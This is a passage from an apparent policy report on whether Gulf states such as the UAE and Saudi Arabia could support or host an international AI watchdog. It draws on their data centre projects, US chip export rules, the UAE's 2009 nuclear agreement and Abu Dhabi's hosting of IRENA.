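The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which the two governments announced in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the 1 GW first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. People often confuse the first phase with the whole campus, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that everything after Stargate is still only planned. Reports also differ on what the cost covers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost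 more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, put the cost of all 5 GW at more than $30 billion, while Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first phase alone.

The first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026. Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the Emirati company building the data centres, said in August that it would deliver them on time. He also said that two 100 MW buildings were up and being fitted with equipment about a year after the announcement, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Even this first part would interest a watchdog, since a site of that size could perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Belfield's threshold, in about two weeks.

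Saudi Arabia has assigned its AI plans to Humain, which the state's Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University, lists a first order of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and a goal of handling 7 per cent of the world's AI work by 2030. He treats the larger numbers as unconfirmed ambitions. Humain has also spread its orders beyond Nvidia. Semafor's *Saudi Arabia snaps up US chips following Trump's visit* (2025) reports a $10 billion venture with AMD, Nvidia's rival, and an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon.

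The United States later approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. A GB300 performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, two and a half times as many as an H100. If Humain used all 35,000 approved chips for a single run at 40 per cent utilisation, it could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days.

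EnterpriseAM cites estimates of about 1 GW of data centres in operation across the Middle East, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning. A watchdog founded in 2027 would therefore have only a few Gulf sites to inspect, and the region's importance to it would depend mostly on buildings that do not exist yet. That has an advantage, because it is easier to agree on cameras and meters before a building opens than to add them afterwards.

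The UAE could also offer good electricity records. Its data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 2 per cent of national consumption. The full campus would need up to a quarter of what the country now uses. The National notes that state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so the government would know how much power each large site was using and could share the readings. Inspectors would still need their own meters, because a government that wanted to hide a site would control the records.

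The UAE cannot by itself show inspectors what the chips are doing. According to Chavez, the UAE provides land, capital and buildings for Stargate, while OpenAI and other American companies supply and run the models, software and cloud services. The UAE could let inspectors into the building to count chips, but they would need the consent of the American tenant, and perhaps of the US government, to see the records of a training run.

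Even the host government might not have the right to enter some parts of a data centre. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Emirati officials have shown interest in such "digital embassies" abroad as a way to protect data in wartime, EnterpriseAM reports. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments keep data in the kingdom under their own laws. If either country wants both digital embassies and inspections, its embassy agreements will have to let inspectors in, or a state could train a model in a facility they had no right to check.

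### What the war changed

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahraini site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", a claim that EnterpriseAM quotes without confirming. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had stored only in one of its UAE zones.

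In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which American troops use. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

Emirati officials responded by rethinking the campus. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which summarises the same report, adds that officials were considering blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was going as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. All the sources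 were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

Spreading data centres across many sites would make inspection harder. If the UAE divided 5 GW into 25 sites of 200 MW, inspectors would have to watch all 25 and find out whether any were training a model together, which new methods are making easier to do across separate sites. Underground halls would be harder to see by satellite, although they would still need power lines and a way to get rid of heat.

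The war also gives the Gulf states a reason to withhold information. An inspector's file on a data centre would include its layout, power supply and cooling, which an attacker would want to know. Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies in this way. The location of Stargate is no longer much of a secret, so the UAE would lose little by confirming it. It would have more reason to keep drawings of the backup power and cooling inside the building and let inspectors read them there.

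### Permission from Washington

The Gulf has depended on American licences since October 2023. That month, the US Commerce Department extended its chip export limits to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and other countries because Chinese companies had been using third countries to get round them, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

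In July 2026 the Department removed much of the burden for the UAE alone. Its rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into the group of close American allies and drew up a list of buyers who need no licence for advanced chips:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027.
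- **Eight American companies**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The Department also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. Anthropic is not on the list even though MGX is an investor, so Emirati investment does not guarantee a place.

G42 and Core42 have until 270 days after the rule took effect to become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. EnterpriseAM notes that the rule does not define a US company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the two might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders, and that Abu Dhabi would probably rather apply than restructure. The choice matters for a watchdog because, if G42 became American, the United States would have direct authority over the company that runs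 the Gulf's largest AI site, and the UAE's role would be closer to a landlord's.

Saudi Arabia's position is less secure than the UAE's. It holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, which Park says "may be ephemeral". She attributes the gap partly to defence ties and partly to compliance, since an American export control officer works with the local authorities in the UAE. It is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Links with China do not explain the difference well, because both countries have them.

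A further American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, even over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which would need about 38 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶.

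Gulf operators already have to identify customers whose computing use is far below most thresholds proposed for a watchdog. Sellers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to explain those checks as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An international inspector would want much the same records, but those records are meant to keep Chinese companies out, and nothing obliges the Americans to share them.

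The Gulf also depends on one American company, Nvidia. AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same approvals, and no rival's chips yet match Nvidia's for training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated with Gulf leaders in person until he left in November 2026. In The National's *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (2026), the analyst Irina Tsukerman expected that governments would have to build relationships with new managers, which could delay projects and reopen agreements. Others quoted in the article expected no major disruption.

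### Money and its conflicts

Gulf funds have invested in most of the leading American developers. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority also has a stake in Anthropic. Oman's state fund invested in xAI in 2024, so even a country without a large data centre can own part of a frontier company.

How much the funds own is mostly unknown. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 shows no Gulf investor with 5 per cent, the level at which the company would have to name them. Investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which would make a 5 per cent stake worth $75 billion to $88 billion. A fund could therefore have a stake worth tens of billions of dollars and still have little say in how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

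A shareholder has most influence when a company needs its money. MGX or the Qatari fund could make its next investment conditional on cooperation with independent testers, much as some lenders require borrowers to pass an environmental review. But a developer with several eager investors could choose one with less demanding terms, and a listed company can raise money from the public. The condition would work only if the large funds agreed on it, and there is no sign that they have discussed doing so.

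In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to invest in the Stargate data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, Reuters reports. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, also says the chip approvals depend on a promise of matching Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. Because the UAE needs the American government's approval for its other projects, it is not in a strong position to make demands of American companies it invests in.

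Emirati investment has raised suspicions in Washington as well. An Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Before the November elections, they had not shown that it did, but they said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal of policy hard to imagine, because American cloud companies and the Gulf have become so dependent on each other.

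For a watchdog, the conflict of interest would be more immediate. If it found a dangerous ability in an Anthropic model and its members had to vote on whether to call for a delay, the UAE and Qatar would be voting on a decision that could affect the value of their own shares. The UAE would also be voting as a landlord and a customer. On 2 November, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production (UA.News, *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję*, 2026). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

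Other countries have similar interests. The United States is home to the developers, and Norway, which launched the September 2026 Call, owns shares in most of the large American technology companies through its oil fund. But the fund holds small stakes in thousands of listed companies, while MGX helps to lead funding rounds and G42 builds the data centres. A watchdog could require every member to publish its holdings and to abstain from cases concerning companies in which it has a large stake. The Gulf states could make such a rule easier to adopt by publishing their own holdings first.

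### Between Washington and Beijing

The Gulf states could also be useful because they get on with both the United States and China. Oman has joined China's AI organisation, Huawei has offered cloud services in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and two of Abu Dhabi's state funds still invest in China. Several Gulf governments also have long experience of mediating between enemies. Such intermediaries might help a watchdog that needed American and Chinese inspectors in the same building.

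In AI, however, the UAE has sided with the United States. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese technology companies. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and "We are not hedging", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He was addressing an American audience while the UAE wanted more chips, which may explain his emphasis. Chinese officials still have no reason to regard a campus full of American chips as neutral.

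The UAE and Qatar have gone further by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. On 15 November 2026 both signed its San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Of these countries, Australia, Singapore and the UAE had also signed the September 2026 Call. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman did not sign the declaration.

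The Pax Silica declaration commits its signatories to protecting sensitive technology from theft and hostile control. It proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It sets no safety standards for models and does not provide for inspectors. Its purpose could even hinder a watchdog with members from rival blocs, since Washington would probably regard a Chinese inspector in an Emirati data centre as the kind of access the declaration is meant to prevent. However, the security group could agree on rules for isolating models during tests.

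Bahrain has a seat on the UN Security Council for 2026 and 2027, and its turn in the monthly presidency should come again in 2027. It could use that month to hold a second meeting on frontier AI, following the one France held in September 2026. Permanent members cannot veto an agenda item, because the agenda is a procedural matter. At the meeting, the Council could hear from testers or from governments whose systems AI agents had entered. Any order to admit inspectors would still face a veto, and Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, is unlikely to press for such an order against American wishes.

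### The nuclear bargain of 2009

The UAE has already accepted unusually strict inspection in exchange for a sensitive technology. In 2008 it announced that it would build nuclear power stations without enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, both of which can also produce material for bombs. Its 2009 agreement with the United States made that promise legally binding. The agreement also required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force, which meant accepting wider inspections by the IAEA. If the UAE broke its promise, the United States could stop cooperating and demand the return of what it had supplied.

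In return, the UAE gained access to American nuclear technology and a reputation that made other suppliers willing to deal with it. Ten days after the agreement took effect in December 2009, the UAE chose a South Korean group to build four reactors at Barakah, using a design that contains American technology. The last reactor began commercial operation in 2024, and the four together supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

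Emirati negotiators also secured the right to ask for renegotiation if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better terms. This makes it harder for Washington to offer concessions to Saudi Arabia, because the UAE could then ask to renegotiate its own agreement.

Saudi Arabia has for more than a decade refused to make the same promise. It has its own uranium and wants to keep the option of enriching it. The crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a nuclear weapon as soon as possible if Iran did, which made American legislators more reluctant to compromise. Saudi Arabia has not adopted an Additional Protocol either, though in 2024 it asked to end an arrangement that had spared it most routine inspections. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared that they had finished negotiating an agreement on civil nuclear energy, but they did not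 publish its terms, so the declaration did not show whether Saudi Arabia had given up enrichment.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia were offered much the same nuclear bargain but valued it differently. The UAE had no enrichment plant and almost no uranium industry, and it wanted to build reactors quickly, so it gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia saw the same promise as giving up a response to Iran. An agreement to supply chips in exchange for inspections would probably divide governments in the same way, according to what each hoped to do with the chips.

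### Could chips for inspection work in the same way?

Under a similar agreement for AI, the UAE might promise that nobody on its territory would carry out an undeclared training run above an agreed threshold. It would let an international team count the chips, read the electricity meters and check customer records at every large site. The United States would then approve chip sales for several years at a time, and could suspend them if the inspectors reported a breach.

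Parts of this already exist between companies and governments. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, the US Commerce Department offered data centres in the Middle East easier access to chips in 2024 if they disclosed their customers and security arrangements, reported regularly and accepted visits by American officials. The same year, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and the two companies signed an "assurance agreement". Chavez reports that a joint committee was to meet every quarter to check G42's compliance, and that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The companies never published the agreement, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. But a Gulf company has accepted outside supervision in return for technology, and American chips arrived within months.

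There are four reasons to doubt that the nuclear bargain would transfer easily.

The first difficulty is technical. A country can buy reactor fuel instead of enriching uranium, so the UAE could give up enrichment, the dangerous activity, and still run reactors. But training a frontier model and answering customers' questions use the same chips. If the UAE promised not to train above a threshold, inspectors would have to keep checking what the chips were doing, whereas the IAEA can see that a site it has visited has no enrichment plant.

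Second, inspectors for the nuclear bargain already existed, because the IAEA had been working for half a century when the UAE signed. For AI, the only inspectors available are American officials, whose job is to keep chips away from China. They would have no reason to stop an American company from training a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi.

Third, according to Chavez, experts in 2025 expected the licence terms to ban Chinese personnel and allow American inspections. The July 2026 rule sets no such conditions for approved buyers, but any later approval could include them. An international team with Chinese members might then break the UAE's promises to Washington. A team drawn from the countries that signed the Call would avoid this problem, though China would have less reason to trust its findings.

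The UAE now gets its chips without international inspection, much as importers once bought uranium without going through the IAEA. A watchdog would have no chips to offer, so only the United States or the other countries in the supply chain could make inspection a condition of sale.

The April 2027 deadline could provide an opening, because G42 will probably have to ask for a new approval, and the Commerce Department judges applicants partly on their ability to comply and their record. G42 could invite independent inspectors into its buildings and present the results as evidence that it can be trusted. The inspections would at first be voluntary and cover only the number and location of chips. For the UAE, the main commercial danger of accepting inspections first is that American companies would move their work to a neighbour with looser rules. To prevent this, the UAE could ask for a clause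 like the one in its nuclear agreement, so that Saudi Arabia would not get the same chips with fewer checks.

### What Emirati officials want

Two weeks after the UAE's foreign minister signed the September 2026 Call, Faisal Al Bannai gave the fullest account of a senior Emirati official's views on AI safety. He advises the president and heads the Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees the country's state AI research. In Abu Dhabi on 6 October, he said that a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, with stricter checks where a model can hurt people, as in hospitals or traffic.

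Al Bannai had no faith in a pause. "Nobody is going to slow down," he said, and later, "The genie is out of the box." These remarks are consistent with support for a body that tests models and sets standards, but hard to reconcile with support for one that could stop a training run. The Call is compatible with both kinds of body. If he speaks for his government, the UAE would favour a watchdog similar to Accascina's testing unit and resist anything like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

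His prediction was too broad, since OpenAI had delayed some of its training that summer. It is more defensible if he means that no government or company will hold back for long while its rivals continue, but that is also the usual argument for verification.

Al Bannai also said his country wants to understand the models it uses because a country that cannot see or change a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". The UAE uses the best American models and builds smaller open ones itself. His council's Technology Innovation Institute once built models that competed with the largest language models, but it has turned to specialised ones, some with as few as 90 million parameters. The UAE therefore has few frontier projects of its own for inspectors to examine. It would be asking for checks mainly on its suppliers and tenants, so it would give up little by supporting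 testing, though that does not make the request unreasonable.

CNN's Becky Anderson told him that the Emirati state is at once an investor, regulator, customer and builder of AI. He acknowledged the tension and answered that governments could not wait for a perfect formula. This does not answer her point, because an independent tester is a fairly simple remedy and he had just recommended one for companies. The UAE could apply his principle to itself by letting foreign experts test the models its ministries and state companies use, and by publishing the results.

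### Swing states or dependent states?

Some people call the Gulf countries *swing states*, meaning that their choices can tip the balance between the United States and China. Some evidence supports this. American companies want Gulf money, land and cheap energy, and the American government wants to keep Huawei out. In less than three years, the UAE moved from a list of countries that might leak chips to China to a list of close allies. Soliman describes sovereignty as "a spectrum of growing autonomy" and thinks that a place in America's computing network will, in time, make the Gulf harder for any one power to control.

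The other reading is that the Gulf states build only what Washington permits. The chips, the most important software and the approvals are American. The UAE won its better status by giving up Chinese technology and paying for data centres in the United States, and two of its flagship companies could lose their privileges after nine months. Al Bannai said that a country has sovereign AI only if it can evolve, test and modify the technology, and the UAE cannot do that with the closed American models it relies on.

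The two readings apply to different periods. A state has the most bargaining power before it commits itself, and the UAE used that position well between 2023 and 2026. It has now removed Chinese equipment and designed its largest site around Nvidia, so a threat to turn to China would be slow and expensive to carry out. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese links, which makes it a little freer to turn to China, but its weaker access to American chips gives it less to bargain with. Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain have too little computing power for their choice of supplier to affect the United States or China much.

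On this evidence, the Gulf states could strengthen a watchdog that the United States tolerated, but they could not make the United States accept one. Without American approval, they can still pay for testers, report incidents on their own territory and publish their shareholdings. As large customers, they can also refuse, without waiting for a treaty, to use a model in a hospital or an oil company until somebody independent has tested it. An AI company that wants ADNOC's business has a reason to agree to such testing.

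Pressing Washington would be more awkward. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), the members discussed what the proposed working groups could deliver within six months, or by about May 2027. The UAE could use the security group to argue for independent testing. But G42's chip approval runs out in April, so Emirati diplomats would be urging the Americans to accept outside checks while also asking them to renew it.

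## What a host state gains and must provide

A Gulf state could also host an AI watchdog. No Gulf government is known to have made a formal bid, and there is nothing to bid for until governments agree to create the body. But in 2009 the UAE's capital, Abu Dhabi, beat Bonn and Vienna to become the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on renewable power. IRENA's members are now 170 states and the European Union, and its history is the best guide to what a Gulf host would offer and get in return.

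### How members choose a seat

The members of an international body choose its seat, usually after several governments have made offers. For IRENA, a Preparatory Commission of all the states that had signed its founding treaty made the choice. The rules in IRENA (2009) gave governments three months to send sealed offers to a committee of five states that were not bidding. The committee would summarise the offers for all the signatories, and each bidder would then make a short presentation. The chair would first look for a consensus. If he found none, the members would vote by secret ballot, and the bidder with the fewest votes would drop out after each round.

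The Commission asked bidders to host IRENA what immunities they would grant, how long visas would take, how big the building was, who would pay for repairs, and how much money the government would add. It also asked about schools, crime and local attitudes to international organisations. It did not ask about a bidder's relations with other members, and it counted a strong renewable energy industry as an advantage. Neither choice did much harm, because IRENA does not carry out inspections. The founders of an AI watchdog would have to ask about the host's relations with rival powers, and they should treat a large AI industry as a possible conflict of interest.

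### What a headquarters agreement contains

Once the members have chosen a seat, the organisation and the host negotiate a headquarters agreement. IRENA's *Report of the Chair of the Headquarters Agreement Working Group* (2010) contains the draft of an interim agreement with the UAE, which covers most of what such treaties deal with:

- **Premises.** The UAE provides the offices free of charge. Emirati officials may enter only with the director-general's consent, except in an emergency such as an uncontrolled fire. The organisation can make its own rules inside the building. If it claims that an Emirati law conflicts with one of them, its own rule applies until arbitrators decide.
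- **Staff.** Senior staff have the same immunities as diplomats. Junior staff have less protection for what they do outside their work, and Emirati nationals have less than foreigners. The director-general must lift a staff member's immunity if it would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the organisation's work.
- **Delegates.** The UAE must not obstruct the entry of any member's delegates. It may not arrest them while they are on official business, even if it has no diplomatic relations with their country.
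- **Money and records.** The organisation pays no direct taxes or customs duties. Nobody may search or seize its property, its records and emails are inviolable, and it may send messages in code.

In return, the organisation has to give the government the names, job titles and nationalities of its staff 45 days before they start work. This is harmless for an energy agency, but a watchdog might not want its host to have a complete list of its inspectors, especially if they had to inspect data centres in the host state.

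These protections apply only once the agreement is in force. In October 2010, sixteen months after Abu Dhabi won the bid to host IRENA, the secretariat's legal adviser warned that it still had no immunities in the UAE and was exposed to legal risk. The two sides signed the permanent agreement in June 2012, and the UAE ratified it in October 2013, after which IRENA began accepting applications for permanent missions. A watchdog with secrets to protect could not work for four years without an agreement in force, so its members would be wise to require ratification before it moves in.

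### How a host can keep delegates out

A headquarters agreement can leave the host state with much control over who attends meetings in person, as the United States has shown as host of the United Nations. In November 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, and Arafat spoke there in December. In August 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and dozens of other officials. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

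The 1947 agreement forbids the United States to obstruct people travelling to the UN on official business. But Congress added a national security reservation when it approved the agreement, and American governments have used this to justify refusing entry. The UN does not accept that reading. The UAE's draft agreement with IRENA had a similar reservation in the text itself, which preserved the host's right "to take measures to safeguard its own security". The UAE could therefore have had a better legal case than the United States for turning a delegate away on security grounds.

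Arbitration would come too late to help the delegate. Under the same draft, each side had 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two then had six months to agree on a third. A host that wanted to delay could keep someone out for seven months before the tribunal had all its members. A video link is adequate for a delegate giving a speech, but it would not be for one who had to examine a secret inspection report.

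So far the UAE has behaved better than this clause would require. In 2015 it let Israel open a mission to IRENA in Abu Dhabi, five years before the two countries established diplomatic relations. Khaleej Times' *No change in UAE policy on Israel* reported the Emirati foreign ministry's statement that such missions dealt only with the agency and that its policy on Israel had not changed. Gulf News' *Three diplomats have presented their credentials to IRENA* reported that Iran's ambassador had also been accredited to the agency. Continuing to admit Iranian delegates after the Iranian attacks of March 2026 would be a harder test.

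### How Abu Dhabi won the renewable energy agency

The decision came at a meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 29 June 2009. IRENA's *Report of the Second Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2009) lists three participants for the United States and about 70 for the UAE, including six ministers. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, the foreign minister who signed the September 2026 Call, led the Emirati delegation, which also included Lana Nusseibeh, now a candidate for UN Secretary-General.

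The UAE offered the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) $136 million over six years to base itself in Abu Dhabi, according to Trade Arabia's *Irena to set up HQ in Abu Dhabi*. The offer also included rent-free offices in Masdar City, a new low-carbon district outside Abu Dhabi, and a separate fund of up to $50 million from the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development. DW's *UAE on top* (2009) cites a Der Spiegel report that Germany was prepared to pay €8 million a year, about half the Emirati offer. Emirati organisers also arranged for a promotional video to play on the televisions in delegates' hotel rooms. Critics objected that the UAE, an oil exporter, had the world's largest carbon footprint per person, but it still won the bid.

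The UAE also persuaded more countries to join IRENA. Membership grew from 75 states in January to more than 130 by the time of the decision. This strengthened the agency and probably helped the UAE's bid, since each new member had a vote on where the headquarters would be.

Nobody voted, because Denmark had withdrawn Copenhagen's bid earlier in June and Austria and Germany withdrew theirs at the last moment. US Embassy Cairo's *U.S. Brokers IRENA Headquarters Agreement* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable, credits the American delegation with the agreement. The official record mentions only consultations held by the Egyptian chair, and diplomats have a reason to exaggerate their role when reporting to their own capital. The two accounts agree on who withdrew and in whose favour.

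Under the deal, Bonn got a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna got an office for relations with other international organisations. According to the cable, the UAE agreed on condition that both offices belonged to the secretariat in Abu Dhabi and that Germany and Austria paid for them on top of their normal dues. Germany offered up to €4 million to set up the Bonn centre and €2–3 million a year to run it. In April 2011 Germany itself proposed that Abu Dhabi become the permanent seat, according to the minutes of IRENA's *First session of the Assembly*.

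### What the UAE paid and what it gained

| | UAE | Germany | Whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $7.9 million (28%) | $4.5 million (16%) | $28.4 million |
| 2024–2025, extra payments by the two hosts | $9.1 million (14%) | $10.9 million (17%) | $64.8 million |

The figures for 2012 come from Gulf News' *Single largest contributor to Irena in 2012* (2013), and those for the two-year budget come from IRENA's *Decision on the Work Programme and Budget for 2024-2025*. The rows are not fully comparable because the second leaves out ordinary dues. Including them would widen Germany's lead, since its dues are larger than the UAE's. Neither row counts the value of the free building in Abu Dhabi.

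The UAE was IRENA's largest contributor at first, but by 2024 Germany was paying more for the Bonn centre than the UAE was paying to support the agency's programme. The UAE's original offer of $136 million works out at almost $23 million a year, far above its cash contribution for 2012. The offer may have included the cost of the building, so the gap does not show that the UAE broke its promise. Trade Arabia also reported that the UAE had promised to cover all operating costs permanently. If it did, the promise cannot have included salaries, because members' dues still pay for most of the agency's work.

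The agency had trouble early on despite the money. The members appointed Hélène Pelosse, a French official, as interim head on the day they chose Abu Dhabi. She left in the autumn of 2010 amid disputes over money and management, before the agency had formally begun work. Her successor, Adnan Amin of Kenya, won the permanent post in April 2011 with 76 votes, according to IISD (2011), the reporting service of a Canadian research institute. A new organisation that relies on staff lent by governments can have such problems anywhere. But the episode shows that hosting gave the UAE no right to choose the agency's head, and the present one, Francesco La Camera, is Italian.

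The UAE's main gain from hosting IRENA was that ministers and officials had a reason to come to Abu Dhabi every year. More than 140 countries took part in the agency's assembly in January 2026. The assembly opens a week of energy events that draws some 50,000 visitors. The agency has also been useful to Emirati diplomacy. It had called for tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, and governments adopted that goal at the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai. But the UAE has only one vote, like every other member, and the agency's staff of about 175 is too small to matter to the Emirati economy.

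Hosting IRENA also gave the UAE no means of keeping the United States in the agency. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies, including IRENA, where it owed 22 per cent of members' dues. Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the United States had already failed to pay about $5 million for 2025 and the agency had stopped hiring senior staff. EFE's *IRENA buscará recursos para cubrir brecha del 22 % que deja EEUU* (2026) reported that La Camera said he was looking for other money to fill the gap. He had not yet received formal notice, and a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the year in which a member gives notice.

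The UAE could easily afford to replace the American money. Doing so would roughly double its annual payment as host, from about $4.6 million to $9.5 million, and bring its share of the budget close to 30 per cent. Reporters asked Abdulaziz Alobaidli, a senior executive of the Emirati state energy company Masdar, whether his company might help. According to Martín, in *IRENA cierra su asamblea más polémica por Trump reivindicando las energías renovables*, he replied that Masdar was a company, not a country, but was happy to help those who shared its values.

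If the host state rescued an AI watchdog financially, the inspectors would depend for almost a third of their budget on a government whose data centres they had to check. A limit on the share that any one member may pay would prevent this, but the watchdog would then need a reserve fund to avoid cutting its work when a large member left.

IRENA has stayed in Abu Dhabi despite the war. Its council met there in October 2026 under Emirati chairmanship, with more than 300 participants, according to Al-Ittihad's *انطلاق أعمال الاجتماع الـ«32» لمجلس الوكالة الدولية للطاقة المتجددة «آيرينا» في أبوظبي* (2026).

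### Why Vienna suited the IAEA

Austria had little to offer the IAEA in 1957 except its neutrality. The four powers that had occupied it since the Second World War, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had left in 1955, and Austria had then declared itself permanently neutral. American and Soviet officials could both work in Vienna without feeling they were on the other side's territory. The Agency spent its first two decades in a converted hotel. Since 1979 it has shared a large complex that Austria built for international organisations and rents to them for a few cents a year.

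Austria also has no nuclear power stations. It built one, but voters decided in a 1978 referendum not to switch it on. The Agency's inspectors therefore have little to check there, and Austria has no reactor industry to protect from them. Hosting has not given Austria a permanent seat on the Board of Governors, so it has to win election like most other members.

The IAEA is based in Vienna but has regional inspection offices in Toronto and Tokyo, closer to the many plants it checks in North America and East Asia. Its main laboratories, which analyse inspectors' samples, are in the countryside south-east of Vienna. An AI watchdog could likewise put its secretariat, test laboratory and inspectors in different places.

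### Smaller bodies in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia hosts several digital technology organisations. The Digital Cooperation Organization, which promotes online trade and digital skills, has been based in Riyadh since Saudi Arabia and four other countries founded it in November 2020. It now has 16 member states. Its secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, is Saudi, so the host has had more influence over appointments there than the UAE has had at IRENA.

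Riyadh also hosts the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, approved it in 2023 as a "category 2" centre. Such a centre is associated with UNESCO but legally separate, and the host country normally pays for it. UNESCO's name gives it standing, but other UNESCO members do not run it and have no duty to follow its advice.

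Saudi Arabia was also due to host UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 14 September 2026. Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia's selection to host UNESCO AI ethics forum highlights growing role* (2026) quotes an AI specialist, Intisar Al-Kayyal, who saw this as a sign that the kingdom helps shape the rules for AI as well as buying the technology. Hosting is weak evidence of that, because the forum moves from country to country and was in Thailand the year before.

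None of these bodies inspects anything or holds a company's secrets. They confirm that Saudi Arabia can provide offices, money and an audience, but offer little evidence of whether rival governments would trust it with an inspectorate.

### Would a Gulf seat suit an AI watchdog?

Geneva, Vienna and Singapore are the obvious alternatives to a Gulf capital. All three already house international officials, and Singapore has signed the September 2026 Call. None is a perfect host, so it is useful to compare their weaknesses with those of the Gulf.

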